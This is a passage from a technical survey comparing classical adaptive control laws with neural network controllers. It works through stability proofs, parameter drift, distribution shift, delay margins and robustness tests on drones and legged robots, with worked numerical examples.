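4. No effective bound holds the quantity. With a delay of 0.1, a ceiling of 10 on k keeps the one-state loop stable and a ceiling of 20 does not.

The fourth is the hardest to judge, because a bound works only if it lies inside the range that the real plant tolerates, and that range depends on the dynamics the designer left out. Engineers responded to the counterexamples mostly by adding such restraints to the adaptive law, including leakage, dead zones, projection and normalisation. When Xargay and colleagues flew a law with one of these restraints, the parameters stayed bounded, but the aircraft tracked its commands much less well.

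These conditions do not require the accumulating quantity to be a parameter in the classical sense. A network weight that changes during operation can meet them. A hidden value in a recurrent network with fixed weights can also meet them if the network has learned to sum past errors in that value and nothing makes the sum decay.

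## Stability theory for neural controllers with fixed and changing weights

A neural network with fixed weights is a fixed function, so connecting it to a plant forms a nonlinear system whose equations do not change with time. Ordinary nonlinear control theory covers such systems. The classical results on adaptive laws become relevant only when something in the controller accumulates, which in neural controllers can happen in the memory, the applied input or the weights.

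### Frozen policies

Most policies limit their output to what the actuator can deliver. To see the effect, replace the frozen policy u = −3x with u = −3 tanh x, which has the same slope near zero but never exceeds 3 in either direction. On the one-state plant with a = 1, the loop becomes

dx/dt = x − 3 tanh x + d

Without a disturbance, small deviations shrink, but a deviation above 2.98 grows because the controller can no longer offset the plant's own tendency to diverge. A constant disturbance d above 1.30, the maximum of 3 tanh x − x for positive x, also drives the deviation permanently away from zero.

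A frozen policy can therefore become unstable even though its weights do not drift. Unmodelled dynamics can also destabilize it. If the policy's slope near zero were 20 instead of 3, the delay of 0.1 from the earlier example would make the loop oscillate, though the input limit would keep the oscillation small.

These failures differ from those of adaptive laws in their timing. As long as the plant stays the same, a frozen policy responds to a given starting state and disturbance in the same way on the first day and the thousandth. An engineer can therefore learn a lot about it from a few minutes of testing, which would have revealed little about the slow drift of the gain k.

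### A finite window of history

A history-conditioned controller uses only the last H steps. If we count this stored history as part of the state, the combined system again has fixed equations, but with more variables. As long as the measurements and inputs stay bounded, everything the network computes from them also stays bounded, which rules out the kind of drift found in classical adaptive control.

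There is one way round the window, which is the controller's own past actions. Even with H = 1, a network could learn

u_t = u_{t−1} − c x_t

This adds up every deviation since the controller was switched on. Engineers call it integral action and often use it deliberately because it removes steady errors. It can fail through windup, in which the sum keeps growing after the actuator reaches its limit. But here the sum is the input itself, so an operator can see it and the controller can clip it, whereas the gain k was neither visible to an operator nor clipped.

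A finite window can still give a bad estimate when recent data contain little information. Take a discrete-time version of the plant, x_{t+1} = a x_t + u_t + d_t, and a controller that estimates a from the latest step alone:

â_t = (x_t − u_{t−1}) / x_{t−1} = a + d_{t−1}/x_{t−1}

The controller then applies u_t = −â_t x_t, which would cancel the deviation in one step if the estimate were right. The estimate is badly wrong when x_{t−1} is small compared with the disturbance d. Suppose that d is always 0.01, x starts at 0.001 and the estimate starts out correct.

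| t | Deviation x | Error in the estimate, â − a |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.010 | 10 |
| 2 | −0.090 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.100 | −0.11 |
| 4 | 0.021 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.008 | 0.47 |

A controller given the true value of a would have held x at 0.01, but with this one x reaches 0.1. The large deviation then supplies the missing information about a, so the estimate improves and x shrinks until it is so small that the estimate goes wrong again. A smaller burst follows, peaking at 0.044 when t = 10. The controller bursts much as a classical adaptive law can, even though nothing has accumulated. If x had started at 0.0001, it would have peaked at about 1.

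A longer window helps against random noise, since averaging over H steps reduces the error by a factor of roughly the square root of H, but it delays the response to a real change. Training may also help. When the data contain no information about a, the guess with the smallest average squared error is the average of a over the training plants. A network trained on quiet, noisy stretches should therefore learn to fall back towards that average, an effect similar to leakage. There is no reason to expect this from a network trained without such stretches.

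### Recurrent state

A recurrent network updates its hidden values by a fixed rule, h_{t+1} = F(h_t, x_t, u_t), with no set cutoff after which old data stop affecting them. If F shrinks differences between hidden values by a factor of 0.99 per step, an observation keeps 37 per cent of its influence after 100 steps and almost none after 1,000. This fading works like leakage. If the factor is 1, the hidden value is a running total and can drift as k did.

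Training determines how large the stored values can grow in long short-term memory, a common recurrent design. Each step multiplies a stored value by a learned factor between 0 and 1 and adds at most 1. With the factor at 0.99 the stored value cannot exceed 100, but at 0.9999 it can reach 10,000. The network reads the stored value through a tanh, whose output barely changes when its input is very large, so the controller stops responding to whatever that value was supposed to track.

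Designers can also build in a limit. Saccani, Furieri and Ferrari-Trecate (2026), in *Stability-Preserving Online Adaptation of Neural Closed-loop Maps*, use a recurrent network whose gain (the ratio of output size to input size) stays below a chosen number whatever its weights are. They place the network in a scheme called internal model control. At each step, the controller subtracts a model's prediction from the measured state and passes only the remainder to the network:

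ŵ_t = x_t − f(x_{t−1}, u_{t−1})

If the model f is exact, the remainder is the outside disturbance and the controller's inputs don't affect it, so the feedback loop is in effect cut. The whole system is then stable because a stable network, driven by the disturbance, drives a stable plant. The theorem that Saccani and colleagues build on also covers the converse, that every controller that keeps the loop stable has this form for some stable network.

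The plant must already be stable, or an engineer must first stabilise it with a simple controller. The theorem also requires an exact model, which is the more delicate condition. If the plant is x_{t+1} = 0.5x_t + 1.5u_t + w_{t+1} and the model has 1 in place of 1.5, the remainder ŵ_t, which is the part of x_t that the model does not predict, contains 0.5u_{t−1}. The controller therefore reacts to its own previous input. With the rule u_t = −gŵ_t, each input contributes −0.5g times itself to the next, so the loop is unstable for any g above 2, even though the rule by itself is stable. Like the classical proofs, the theorem depends on what the model leaves out.

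### Gradient descent inside a transformer

Some researchers have proposed that a transformer with fixed weights can learn from its context by doing gradient descent in its activations. If so, history-conditioned controllers might contain an adaptive law.

The claim has a precise version for a simplified transformer in which attention is linear. Let the context consist of pairs (x_{i−1}, x_i) from a system x_i = w x_{i−1} + noise, with w unknown. Given the current value x_t, a single layer can multiply each stored x_i by the product x_{i−1} x_t and average the results:

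prediction = η · (1/T) Σ x_i x_{i−1} · x_t

The factor in front of x_t is the estimate of w from one gradient step of size η, starting from zero, on half the average of (x_i − w x_{i−1})². *In-Context Learning of Linear Dynamical Systems with Transformers* (Cole, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports that several groups had already proved that single-layer linear transformers implement one such step when the examples are independent.

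Successive states of a plant are not independent. Cole and colleagues proved that, with such data, the worst-case prediction error of a broad class of single-layer linear transformers stays above a fixed level however long the context grows. The one-step formula shows how this can happen. With noise of variance 1, the average of x_i x_{i−1} tends to w/(1 − w²), so the estimate is right only if η = 1 − w², which depends on the unknown w. A layer tuned for w = 0.5 has η = 0.75, and when w is 0.9 it estimates w as 3.55. With independent inputs of known variance, a single η is correct for every w.

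Adding layers removes the problem. Cole and colleagues constructed a linear transformer whose squared error falls as log(T)/T, almost the rate of ordinary least squares. Each layer performs one step of an iterative method for solving linear equations. The method's error shrinks by a constant factor per step, so the number of layers only needs to grow as log T. They proved that suitable weights exist, but not whether training finds them.

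Even if training finds them, the result is not an adaptive law. The descent runs through the layers within one time step, then starts again from zero at the next step, on the current window. The gain k retains every earlier change. A transformer of this kind is therefore closer to the windowed estimator in the table above, and shares its weakness to uninformative data.

The approximation results also don't imply that a loop containing the transformer would be stable. They cover systems whose eigenvalues lie between 0 and 1, which settle without any control. Noise of fixed strength keeps those systems moving, so the data are always informative. The systems also have no input, whereas a controller usually has to learn the effect of its own input, and feedback with a constant gain can hide that effect. Under u = −2x, a plant with a = 1 and an input gain of 1 behaves exactly like one with a =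 3 and an input gain of 2, since both give dx/dt = −x. Finally, the theorems bound an average over the noise, but a single bad estimate at the wrong moment can cause a burst.

*LILAD* (Jena, Li and Xie, 2025) provides a stability guarantee for an in-context model, though not for a control loop. One transformer predicts the next state of an unfamiliar system from a short set of examples, and another supplies a Lyapunov function for that system. At each state, the method scales down the prediction until the Lyapunov function falls by a set factor, so the predicted motion always decays. Jena and colleagues assume that every system in the family is stable and has no input. If a real system became unstable, the model would still predict that it settles.

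### A certificate for transformer controllers

In *Generalizable Optimal Control with Transformers*, Bin Mohaya, AL-Sunni and colleagues (2026) certify a complete control loop. They trained one transformer to imitate the linear quadratic regulator, the feedback that minimises a weighted sum of squared deviations and squared inputs for a known linear plant. The transformer receives the weights in that sum and a window of recent states, but no equations for the plant. In their earlier simulations it stabilised the plant in all 9,675 runs, across 28 systems that included motors, robot arms and a vehicle suspension.

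Researchers usually assess an imitator by measuring how closely it matches the expert on the expert's own runs. Bin Mohaya and colleagues prove a bound on the mismatch for new runs, but they point out that the bound implies neither stability nor near-optimal cost. Once the network is in control, its own actions determine which states it reaches.

Their main certificate instead uses an exact formula for the cost. Let e be the difference between the network's control input and the optimal one at each step. The network's extra cost equals a weighted sum of e² over the steps, if its total cost includes the optimal cost of finishing from the last state.

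For the scalar plant x_{t+1} = x_t + u_t with cost Σ(x² + u²), the optimal rule is u = −0.618x, with a total cost of 1.618x₀². If the network has instead learned u = −0.5x, then e = 0.118x and the weight on e² is 2.618. The formula then gives an excess cost of 0.049x₀², or 3 per cent of the optimum. Adding up the costs directly gives a total of 1.667x₀², which agrees.

For each of the 28 systems, the threshold was the largest relative extra cost in 200 simulations. The test then counted how many of 1,000 new simulations, each 500 steps long, exceeded that threshold. If none do, a binomial calculation gives 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is below 0.3 per cent, because at any higher rate the chance of seeing none in 1,000 simulations would be less than one in twenty. The bound on this rate was at most 3.1 per cent for every system.

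The thresholds vary widely. Twenty systems had thresholds below 10 per cent extra cost, and the suspension's was under a thousandth of one per cent. The threshold for the inverted pendulum, the kind of plant for which stability matters most, was 1,100 per cent, and the worst of the 1,000 runs had a cost 63 times the optimum. The pendulum is one of 13 systems outside the original training set, for which a separate copy of the transformer was first fine-tuned.

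The certificate covers linear plants with noise-free measurements of the full state, for at most 500 steps. The simulations draw the plant's parameters from within 10 per cent of their nominal values, the costs from the training set, and the starting states from the training distribution (half the usual region for the Segway). Each simulation keeps its plant fixed, so the certificate does not cover plants that change during operation.

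It also treats the controller as a black box. A frozen policy that tolerated a 10 per cent change in parameters could receive the same certificate, so the numbers do not show how much the transformer adapts. The transformer's inputs and outputs are scaled using averages from each system's own optimal runs, so the scaling already contains some information about the plant.

Bin Mohaya and colleagues also prove a deterministic guarantee. If the network's error stays below a constant inside some region, and that region is large enough, then every run that starts in a certain part of it remains there forever. This is much closer to a classical stability theorem. But they did not calculate the constants for any of the 28 systems, so no one knows whether the conditions hold.

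### A gradient step beside an adaptive law

When the weights change in operation, the comparison with adaptive control becomes direct. Suppose that a network computes u from x and its weights w, and an algorithm reduces the squared error e²/2 by gradient descent. The chain rule gives

w_{k+1} = w_k − η · e · (∂e/∂u) · (∂u/∂w)

The standard adaptive law is dθ/dt = −γ e φ. The terms correspond as follows.

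| Adaptive law | Gradient step | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptation gain γ | Step size η | Training usually shrinks η over time; an adaptive law keeps γ up so that it can follow later changes |
| Measured error e | Error e | Reinforcement learning replaces e with an estimate of future reward or cost |
| Signal φ that the parameter multiplies | Sensitivity of the output to each weight, ∂u/∂w | The designer can measure φ, while ∂u/∂w depends on the current weights |
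| Sign of the plant's input gain, known in advance | Effect of the input on the error, ∂e/∂u | The algorithm needs a model or an estimate of this effect |

Gaudio and colleagues also find a parallel between the proofs. The Lyapunov argument bounds the integral of e² by a constant that depends on the starting errors. Online-learning theory bounds regret, the total cost of the parameters actually used minus the cost of the best fixed parameters in hindsight. A constant bound on the integral corresponds to regret that stops growing. The parallel is imperfect for a controller because regret compares two sets of parameters on the same sequence of costs, but different parameters would have moved the plant differently and produced different costs.

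### Repairs and their counterparts

Each modification that engineers made to adaptive laws to limit adaptation after the counterexamples has a similar technique in network training. The last two columns show each modification applied to the plant dx/dt = x + u + d with u = −kx.

| Adaptive law | Network training | Effect on k | Cost or limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leakage, dk/dt = x² − σk | Weight decay | With σ = 0.01 and a constant d = 1, k settles near 5.3 | With no disturbance, x settles at 0.1 instead of 0 |
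| Projection, which stops a parameter at a boundary | Weight clipping | k stops at the ceiling | With a delay of 0.1, the ceiling must be below 15.1 |
| Normalisation, which divides the rate by 1 + μφ² | Bounded steps | k rises more slowly when the signals are large | k can still drift |
| Dead zone, which halts adaptation while the error is small | Skipped updates | If adaptation stops whenever x is below 0.2, a constant d = 1 takes k to 6 and no further | The designer must know how large d can be |

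Even with leakage, k settles higher when it is driven harder. With d = 10 instead of 1, it settles near 22, which is unstable with the delay. The steady deviation of 0.1 arises because leakage pulls k towards zero, and x has to keep pushing k up to the value that holds the plant. Pulling k towards 3 instead removes this deviation, because the plant is stable at that value. Similarly, decaying a network's weights towards zero moves it towards no control at all, so it is better to decay them towards the values they had when the network entered service. Gaudio and colleagues also describe the e-modification, a variant of leakage that multiplies the pull by the size of the error, so that the pull fades as the error does.

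They pair the dead zone with early stopping, but early stopping ends training permanently, while a dead zone only suspends adaptation and lets it resume when the error grows. A rule that skips some updates does the same as a dead zone.

Normalisation prevents one of the classical failures. In the plant with an overlooked second lag, stability depended on γr². Normalisation divides this quantity by 1 + μr², so it never exceeds γ/μ, and keeping γ/μ below 2 makes the loop stable for every constant command.

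Adam, the most common algorithm for training networks, normalises differently. It divides each step by the recent size of the gradient itself, so its steps do not shrink when the gradients do. A weaker disturbance made k drift more slowly, but under Adam, faint noise in the gradient can move the weights about as fast as strong noise.

### Where the match fails

All of these classical results assume that the controller's output is linear in its parameters. A network's output is not linear in its weights, and two weights are enough to show the consequences. Let u = −w₁w₂x, a network with two layers and no curvature in its response to x. Its overall gain is k = w₁w₂, and gradient adaptation gives

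dw₁/dt = w₂x² and dw₂/dt = w₁x²

Choose target weights with w₁\*w₂\* = a + 1, write w̃₁ and w̃₂ for the errors, and try the same kind of Lyapunov function as before, V = (x² + w̃₁² + w̃₂²)/2. With one weight, the terms containing the unknown error cancelled and left −x². Now a product remains:

dV/dt = −x² (1 − w̃₁w̃₂)

V is guaranteed to decrease only while w̃₁w̃₂ is below 1, meaning the weights are close enough to the target, so the proof that previously held from every starting point now holds only locally.

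The global guarantee is also lost. If the weights start at 1 and −1, then k = −1. The rule moves both weights towards zero at the same rate, so k approaches zero but never becomes positive, and the deviation grows without limit. With a single weight, the same plant recovers from k = −1. The failure requires an exact balance between the two weights, because any imbalance eventually lets k become positive.

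Drift is also faster. When the two weights are equal, k rises at the rate 2kx², so the effective adaptation gain increases with k. Under a constant disturbance, k then grows as the square root of time instead of the cube root.

Projection also becomes harder to apply. Suppose the plant tolerates k up to 15. The weight pairs (1, 15) and (15, 1) both give k = 15 and produce identical controllers, but their midpoint, (8, 8), gives k = 64. The safe weights therefore do not form a simple region that a boundary could enclose. Clipping each weight at 3.8 would keep k below 15, but with four layers the same limit would allow a gain of 209. In a large network, weight limits tight enough to guarantee a safe gain would usually leave the controller too weak to be useful.

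### Restricting which updates may take effect

One response is to constrain the network's behaviour and leave the weights free. Switching between controllers can destabilise a system even if each controller is stable on its own. Consider a plant with two states (p, q) whose controller sets the next state. Controller A commands (2q, 0) and controller B commands (0, 2p). Either controller alone brings every starting state to zero within two steps. Alternating between them, starting with A, takes (0, 1) to (2, 0), then (0, 4), then (8, 0), so the nonzero state doubles at every step.

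Saccani and colleagues derive a condition that prevents this. In their internal-model scheme, new weights may take effect only when the state is small enough, and how small depends on the gains:

(plant gain) × (gain of the new controller + 1) × (size of the state) ≤ r

Here r is a budget that the designer sets for each update. With a plant gain of 2, a controller gain of 4 and a budget of 0.5, the state must be at most 0.05. The controller's internal state is reset to zero at each update. The proof shows that, between two updates, the deviation is at most the budget for that interval plus a fixed multiple of the disturbance during it, so errors from successive updates do not accumulate.

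The budgets must shrink fast enough for the sum of their squares to be finite if the disturbances die out, but they need only be bounded if the disturbances are merely bounded. If an update fails the test, the old controller stays in use. The test involves only gains and the state, so the optimisation that produces the new weights can stop early or give poor results without endangering stability.

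Saccani and colleagues tested the method only in simulation. Two simulated robots had to pass through a narrow gap, with an update attempted every two steps. Over 50 runs, the average cost was 35 per cent lower than with a fixed network trained in advance. When sudden impulses were added, the reduction was 40 per cent. The guarantee still requires a plant that is stable or already stabilised, a known limit on its gain and an accurate model. Saccani and colleagues list robustness to model error as future work, so the theorem does not yet cover the unmodelled dynamics under which the classical laws failed.

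### An adaptive inner loop

The design by Annaswamy and colleagues, an adaptive law underneath a policy trained in advance, avoids the trouble with nonlinear weights by never changing them. The policy controls a reference copy of the plant. The adaptive law adjusts a separate set of parameters Θ that enter the input linearly:

dΘ/dt = −Γ Bᵀ P e Φᵀ

Here e is the difference between the real state and the reference state, Φ lists the measured signals, Γ sets the adaptation rates, B describes how the input enters the plant, and P comes from the Lyapunov function. For the standard error equation, the tracking and parameter errors stay bounded from any initial condition, and e tends to zero if Φ is bounded. Annaswamy and colleagues extend this to certain nonlinear plants and add momentum to the adaptation law, so that each parameter change includes part of the previous one.

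The conditions resemble those of the 1980s proofs. The controller must measure the full state. In the simpler of the two classes of plant, the nonlinear part must enter through the same channels as the input, so that the input can cancel it. The policy must also keep the reference copy stable near its operating point. Most reinforcement learning does not ensure this, so the paper recommends training methods that add a stability constraint. If the actuators have limits, the guarantee covers only starting points within a bounded region.

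The proof allows for uncertainty only in the plant's parameters. The standard error equation includes no disturbance or overlooked lag, so the counterexamples still apply unless an engineer adds one of the restraints. Annaswamy and colleagues also prove that the parameter estimates converge to the true values under persistent excitation, and they say that avoiding bursts is one of the main reasons to want this convergence.

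### An adaptive critic for flight

In *Action-Increment-Constrained Policy Optimization for Smooth Online Adaptive Critic Flight Control*, Li and van Kampen (2025) change the network weights while the controller runs. Their system controls a simulated aircraft's angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. One network, the critic, estimates the future cost of each state, and another, the actor, computes the control input. A least-squares estimator fits a local linear model of the aircraft, including Ĝ, the effect of the input on the state. The controller then uses the critic and Ĝ to adjust the actor's weights in the direction predicted to lower the cost.

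The proof shows that the errors in both networks' weights eventually stay within a bound, provided that the learning rates are low enough. The permitted rates fall as the signals in the networks and the estimated effect of the input grow. The proof assumes noise-free measurements of the full state and persistent excitation. A varying command and deliberate noise on the input provide this excitation.

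This is weaker than a proof that the aircraft stays stable. The proof assumes upper limits on the state and on several of the weight errors, although it is meant to show that those errors are bounded. It also treats the ideal weights as constant, but Li and van Kampen remark elsewhere that they are different for each state.

The bound on the estimator's error depends on excitation in the usual way. Each step multiplies the bound by a factor that is below 1 when new data are informative in every direction. When some direction gets no new data, the factor rises to 1, so the bound stops shrinking and each change in the aircraft's behaviour adds to it.

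Li and van Kampen also warn that the estimate Ĝ, which starts at zero, may have the wrong sign early on, reversing the direction in which the actor's weights move. In a one-dimensional example, the plant is x_{t+1} = x_t + u_t and the actor is u_t = −kx_t. If the estimated effect of u_t is +1, which is correct, the update drives k to 1, and the deviation is removed in one step. If the estimate is −1, the update drives k to −1, which would be ideal if the estimate were correct. On the real plant, the deviation then doubles at every step.

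The classical proofs assumed that the designer knew this sign. Li and van Kampen assume that the estimator eventually estimates it correctly, and they check this in simulation. Until then, the actor can learn to push the aircraft the wrong way, restrained only by the limit on its output.

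## Stress tests of frozen policies under changed conditions

Distribution shift, a mismatch between the conditions in training and in use, does more harm in a feedback loop than in a task such as labelling photographs, because a controller's mistake alters its next measurement, whereas mislabelling one photograph does not change the next.

### How a small error grows

Take a plant that moves in discrete steps:

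x_{t+1} = 1.5x_t + u_t + d

When d = 0, the ideal input is −1.5x, which removes the deviation in one step. Suppose that x stayed between 0 and 1 throughout training, and that the network learned to output −1.5x + 0.05 on that range. It had no data for larger x, so suppose its output there stays at −1.45, its value at x = 1. The error is 0.05 everywhere in the trained range, but 1.55 at x = 2 and 3.05 at x = 3.

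The next test adds a steady disturbance d that training lacked, such as wind. With d = 0.94, x settles at 0.99, so testing only at this level would not reveal the failure that occurs at d = 1. With d = 1, the first step takes x to 1.05, just outside the trained range. The error there is 0.125, so the next step takes x to 1.125, where the error is larger again. x then rises through 1.24, 1.41, 1.66 and 2.04, and passes 10 on the twelfth step.

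The actuator limit in u = −3 tanh x had a similar effect, but an engineer can look up that limit on a datasheet and can't do the same for the edge of the training data. Errors also don't always compound. If the plant multiplied x by 0.5 at each step instead of 1.5, a network with the same gap in its training would let x settle at 1.1 when d = 1.

### Plant, sensors and task

The effect of a change on a frozen policy depends on the kind of change as much as its size. A change in the plant, such as a worn motor or a leg fault, alters how the plant responds to the input and can make the loop unstable. A leg fault can make a pretrained quadruped policy collapse, and the frozen policy u = −3x, which is stable on the one-state plant with a = 1, becomes unstable once a passes 3. If a stays at 1 but the sensor reads too high by b, the resting point moves to −1.5b, and deviations from that point die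 away as fast as before. A new task, such as following a faster path, changes neither the plant nor the sensors, but it may take the plant to states that training did not cover. This does no harm with a linear policy, but with a network it can start the runaway described above.

Some faults are hard to trace to one component. Equal delays in the sensor and the actuator have the same effect on the total delay around the loop, so a policy that fails with one will usually fail with the other.

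### Delay and stability margins

Wafi (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Smith-Predictor Delay Compensation*, trained a policy in simulation on a slow process (time constant 156 seconds) with a sticking valve and no delay. With the weights fixed, Wafi then inserted delays of 5 to 300 seconds between the input and its effect. The policy worked up to about 20 seconds and did worse beyond that. On an unstable version of the process, where deviations grow by themselves instead of dying away, the policy already tracked worse at 10 seconds than it had on the stable version. Two conventional controllers also deteriorated as the delay rose, and diverged at 300 seconds.

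A Smith predictor, a classical method from 1957, removed much of the difficulty caused by the delay without changing the policy's weights. It runs a model of the plant twice, once with the delay and once without, and adds the difference between the two outputs to the measurement. If the model is exact, the policy receives the signal a delay-free plant would have produced, which is the kind it was trained on. With the predictor, tracking on the unstable plant hardly depended on the delay.

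The predictor in turn depends on its model. For linear controllers on stable plants, Wafi proves a limit on how wrong the assumed delay may be. For a proportional controller with gain K on this process, the limit works out to 41/K seconds, so the assumed delay can be off by 41 seconds when K = 1 but only about 4 seconds when K = 10. The proof does not cover the neural policy or the unstable plant.

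Engineers summarise such tolerances as margins. The gain margin is the factor by which the loop's gain can change before the loop goes unstable, and the delay margin is the longest extra delay the loop can tolerate. *Robust Model-free Reinforcement Learning with Multi-objective Bayesian Optimization* (2019) describes how to measure a delay margin without a model. The tester resets the plant near its resting state, runs the policy on measurements that are d steps old, checks whether the plant settles, and repeats the test with another d.

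For u = −3x, the delay margin is 0.44 time units when a = 1 and 0.38 when a = 2, so this change in the plant also reduces the delay the controller can tolerate. For a neural network, the margin also depends on the operating point at which it is measured. *Aggressive Online Control of a Quadrotor via Deep Network Representations of Optimality* (2019) calculates a delay margin of 63.8 milliseconds for a neural flight controller, but notes that this mostly describes hovering. In simulated manoeuvres with delays of 0, 18 and 36 milliseconds, the controller became less stable as the delay increased, and at 36 milliseconds it could neither follow its path nor hover at the end. A margin measured at rest can therefore greatly overstate the delay a controller can tolerate when the plant is moving.

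Training can require a stability margin. The algorithm in *Stability Margins of Neural Network Controllers* (2024) checks after each reinforcement-learning step whether the new weights meet the required margin, and corrects them if they do not.

### Lost packets and a less stable plant

The most direct comparison with adaptive control comes from Wafi (2026), in *On the Comparison of Reinforcement Learning and Adaptive Control for Linear Systems*. The simulated plant obeys

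z_{k+2} − 0.5z_{k+1} + αz_k = 0.4v_k

where v is the input, rounded to one of a set of levels. Without any input, oscillations grow by a factor of √α per step, which is 1.22 for the nominal α of 1.5. A network carries the input to the plant and sometimes loses a packet, in which case the plant gets no input for that step. Partway through each run, between 10 and 30 seconds in, α jumps to 2.

Wafi trained a policy on the nominal plant, froze it, and compared it with an adaptive controller. Under its training conditions, the policy responded faster and with better damping. It also handled the jump to α = 2 as long as packets arrived. The adaptive controller did better when 15 per cent, 30 per cent or more than 50 per cent of packets were lost. Wafi then varied the size of the jump. The policy kept the plant stable when α became 1 or 2 but failed at 3 and above. The adaptive controller kept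 it stable up to 18, where uncontrolled oscillations grow more than fourfold per step, and a version of it without rounding did so at every value up to 20.

The policy's failure has more to do with its being frozen than with its being learned, since a good fixed linear design would have failed at about the same point. Any fixed linear feedback on z_k and z_{k+1} replaces α by α minus a constant, and the loop can be stable only if the result lies strictly between −1 and 1. No fixed linear controller can therefore stabilise the plant at both α = 1 and α = 3.

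The comparison was also uneven, because only the adaptive controller received acknowledgements of which packets had arrived. It is uncertain how far the tests departed from the policy's training conditions, since Wafi gives the nominal α as 1.5 in the set-up but as 1 when discussing the varied jumps.

The simulated plant has no outside disturbance or sensor noise. The adaptive controller changes its gain in proportion to the error in its prediction of the next state. It normalises its steps and skips the update when a packet is lost, but it has no leakage, so it could plausibly drift under a steady disturbance. The simulations tested the adaptive law on a changing plant, where such laws do well, but not in the long, disturbed, otherwise uneventful runs in which the classical laws failed.

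### Added weight on a quadrotor

On real hardware, a fixed policy can initially outperform a conventional controller. *Robust Outer-Loop Control of Quadrotors via Reinforcement Learning* (Saj, Vemuri and colleagues, 2026) compared a learned policy with a PID controller, the standard industrial feedback controller, which combines the error, its running total and its rate of change. Each controller steered a small Crazyflie drone round a figure of eight at various speeds. The policy lagged less and tracked the path better, especially at high speeds.

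In *Adaptive Outer-Loop Control of Quadrotors via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Saj, Vemuri and colleagues also added weight to the centre of their 31.5-gram drone while a policy trained without disturbances held it in place. The position error was 7.4 centimetres with no load, 8.9 with 7.5 per cent extra mass, 10.1 with 15 per cent and 16.0 with 25 per cent. The policy kept commanding roughly the thrust suited to the unloaded drone, so the drone sagged. A weight on one arm had less effect, with an error of 8.9 centimetres at 11 per cent extra mass.

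This policy is a recurrent network that reads the last 32 observations, so it does have memory. But its training never varied the drone's mass or added outside forces, so it was never rewarded for using that memory to detect a load. A history-conditioned version trained with varied forces kept its error to 3 centimetres or less under the same central loads.

Saj and colleagues did not fly the PID controller with the added weights, so we can't tell whether the policy lost its lead. A PID controller's integral term would eventually remove a steady sag. *Learning End-to-End Control for Omnidirectional Aerial Motion on Overactuated Tilt-rotor Quadrotors* (2026) found that the learned policy held up better under load than model-predictive control, which uses a model to plan ahead at every step. Model-predictive control had the smaller error without a payload, but its error grew about twice as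 fast as the policy's as the load increased. *Leveling the Playing Field* (2025) warns, however, that a conventional controller may do worse than a learned one only because nobody tuned it properly.

### Domain randomisation and its price

Designers usually defend against distribution shift by widening the training distribution. In domain randomisation, they train one policy on many simulated variants of the plant, with masses, motor strengths and other parameters drawn at random.

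Ferede, Blaha and colleagues (2025), in *One Net to Rule Them All*, tested frozen policies on racing drones. Their network computes motor commands from the current state alone, so it is a frozen policy in the strict sense. They measured the parameters of a drone with 3-inch propellers and trained policies with those parameters varied by 0, 10, 20 or 30 per cent. They also trained a general policy on ranges wide enough to include both this drone and a 5-inch one. Each policy flew the real 3-inch drone round a course of gates in three 12-second flights.

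| Variation in training | Gates passed in simulation | Gates passed in real flight | Mean real speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46 | 5–7 | 6.5 |
| 10% | 46 | 38–39 | 7.1 |
| 20% | 43 | 35–36 | 6.5 |
| 30% | 41 | 37 | 6.4 |
| General policy | 42 | 31 | 6.4 |

The policy trained without variation earned the highest reward in simulation but failed on the real drone, even though its simulator used parameters measured on that drone. Training with 10 per cent variation was enough to prevent the failure, and larger variation made the drone slower. The three flights also ran the battery from full to nearly empty, which changes the drone's dynamics a little, and the policies that flew well at the start flew almost as well at the end.

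Randomisation helped only within the range it covered. The 3-inch policy trained with 30 per cent variation crashed in 99.8 per cent of simulated runs on the 5-inch drone, whose parameters lay outside that range. The general policy crashed in 5.4 per cent of runs on the 3-inch drone and 1.2 per cent on the 5-inch. Ferede and colleagues also gave the network past states and actions, or even the drone's true parameters, and were surprised to see no clear improvement.

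Randomisation worked badly for Saj and colleagues, who trained a second policy with random forces of up to 0.1 newtons in each direction, about a third of the drone's weight. A 25 per cent payload adds 0.077 newtons, well within that range. But the policy oscillated even without a payload, with an error of 11.1 centimetres, and the team judged it too dangerous to fly with one. They think it had learned to expect large disturbances all the time and so overreacted to sensor noise.

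The one-state plant shows how that can happen. A fixed gain must exceed every value of a it has to handle. Raising it from 3 to 10 allows for values of a up to 10, but the controller then amplifies sensor noise more than three times as much, and at a = 1 its delay margin falls from 0.44 to 0.15. A policy trained with randomisation can therefore be cautious by flying slowly, as in the races, or by responding with an oversensitive, high gain. Saj and colleagues conclude that stable flight fundamentally requires real-time adaptation. The results from their own randomised policy support that, but the racing drones are good evidence against it as a general rule.

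Another approach is to randomise forces that depend on the robot's state, which can imitate effects that no simulator parameter describes. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) trained walking policies with such disturbances at the joints, then tested them in simulation with springs added to the joints, softer ground and altered feet. It reports that the method kept the robot walking across all random seeds.

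### Who chooses the changes

A stress test covers only the changes its designers thought of, and the result can depend on how they choose those changes. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning in Robotics via Adaptive Gradient-Masked Adversarial Attacks*, Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025) corrupted the sensor readings of a simulated ANYmal, a four-legged robot, while its walking policy stayed fixed. On flat ground, random noise caused no falls in ten episodes and barely slowed the robot. When they trained a second network to choose corruptions within the same size limit, the robot fell four times and its average speed dropped from 3.7 to 2.2 metres per second.

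The second network learned to reduce the robot's reward over the whole episode, so it could exploit errors that build up over many steps. However, there is little evidence that looking ahead mattered. Two simpler attacks, which only tried to distort the current action, also caused four falls, and ten episodes of at most four seconds are too little data to rank the methods. All the stronger attacks used the policy's weights, unlike natural disturbances such as wind and mud. The experiment shows that dangerous inputs exist close to harmless ones, but it doesn't measure how often a robot would encounter them.

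*Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026) reports that researchers in 2024 made advanced walking policies fail by manipulating commands, sensor readings and pushes together, in cases where manipulating one alone did not work. Searches for conditions that make a policy fail are still uncommon for walking robots. *Generating Diverse Challenging Terrains for Legged Robots Using Quality-Diversity Algorithm* (2025) finds much more work on making their controllers robust than on measuring their robustness.

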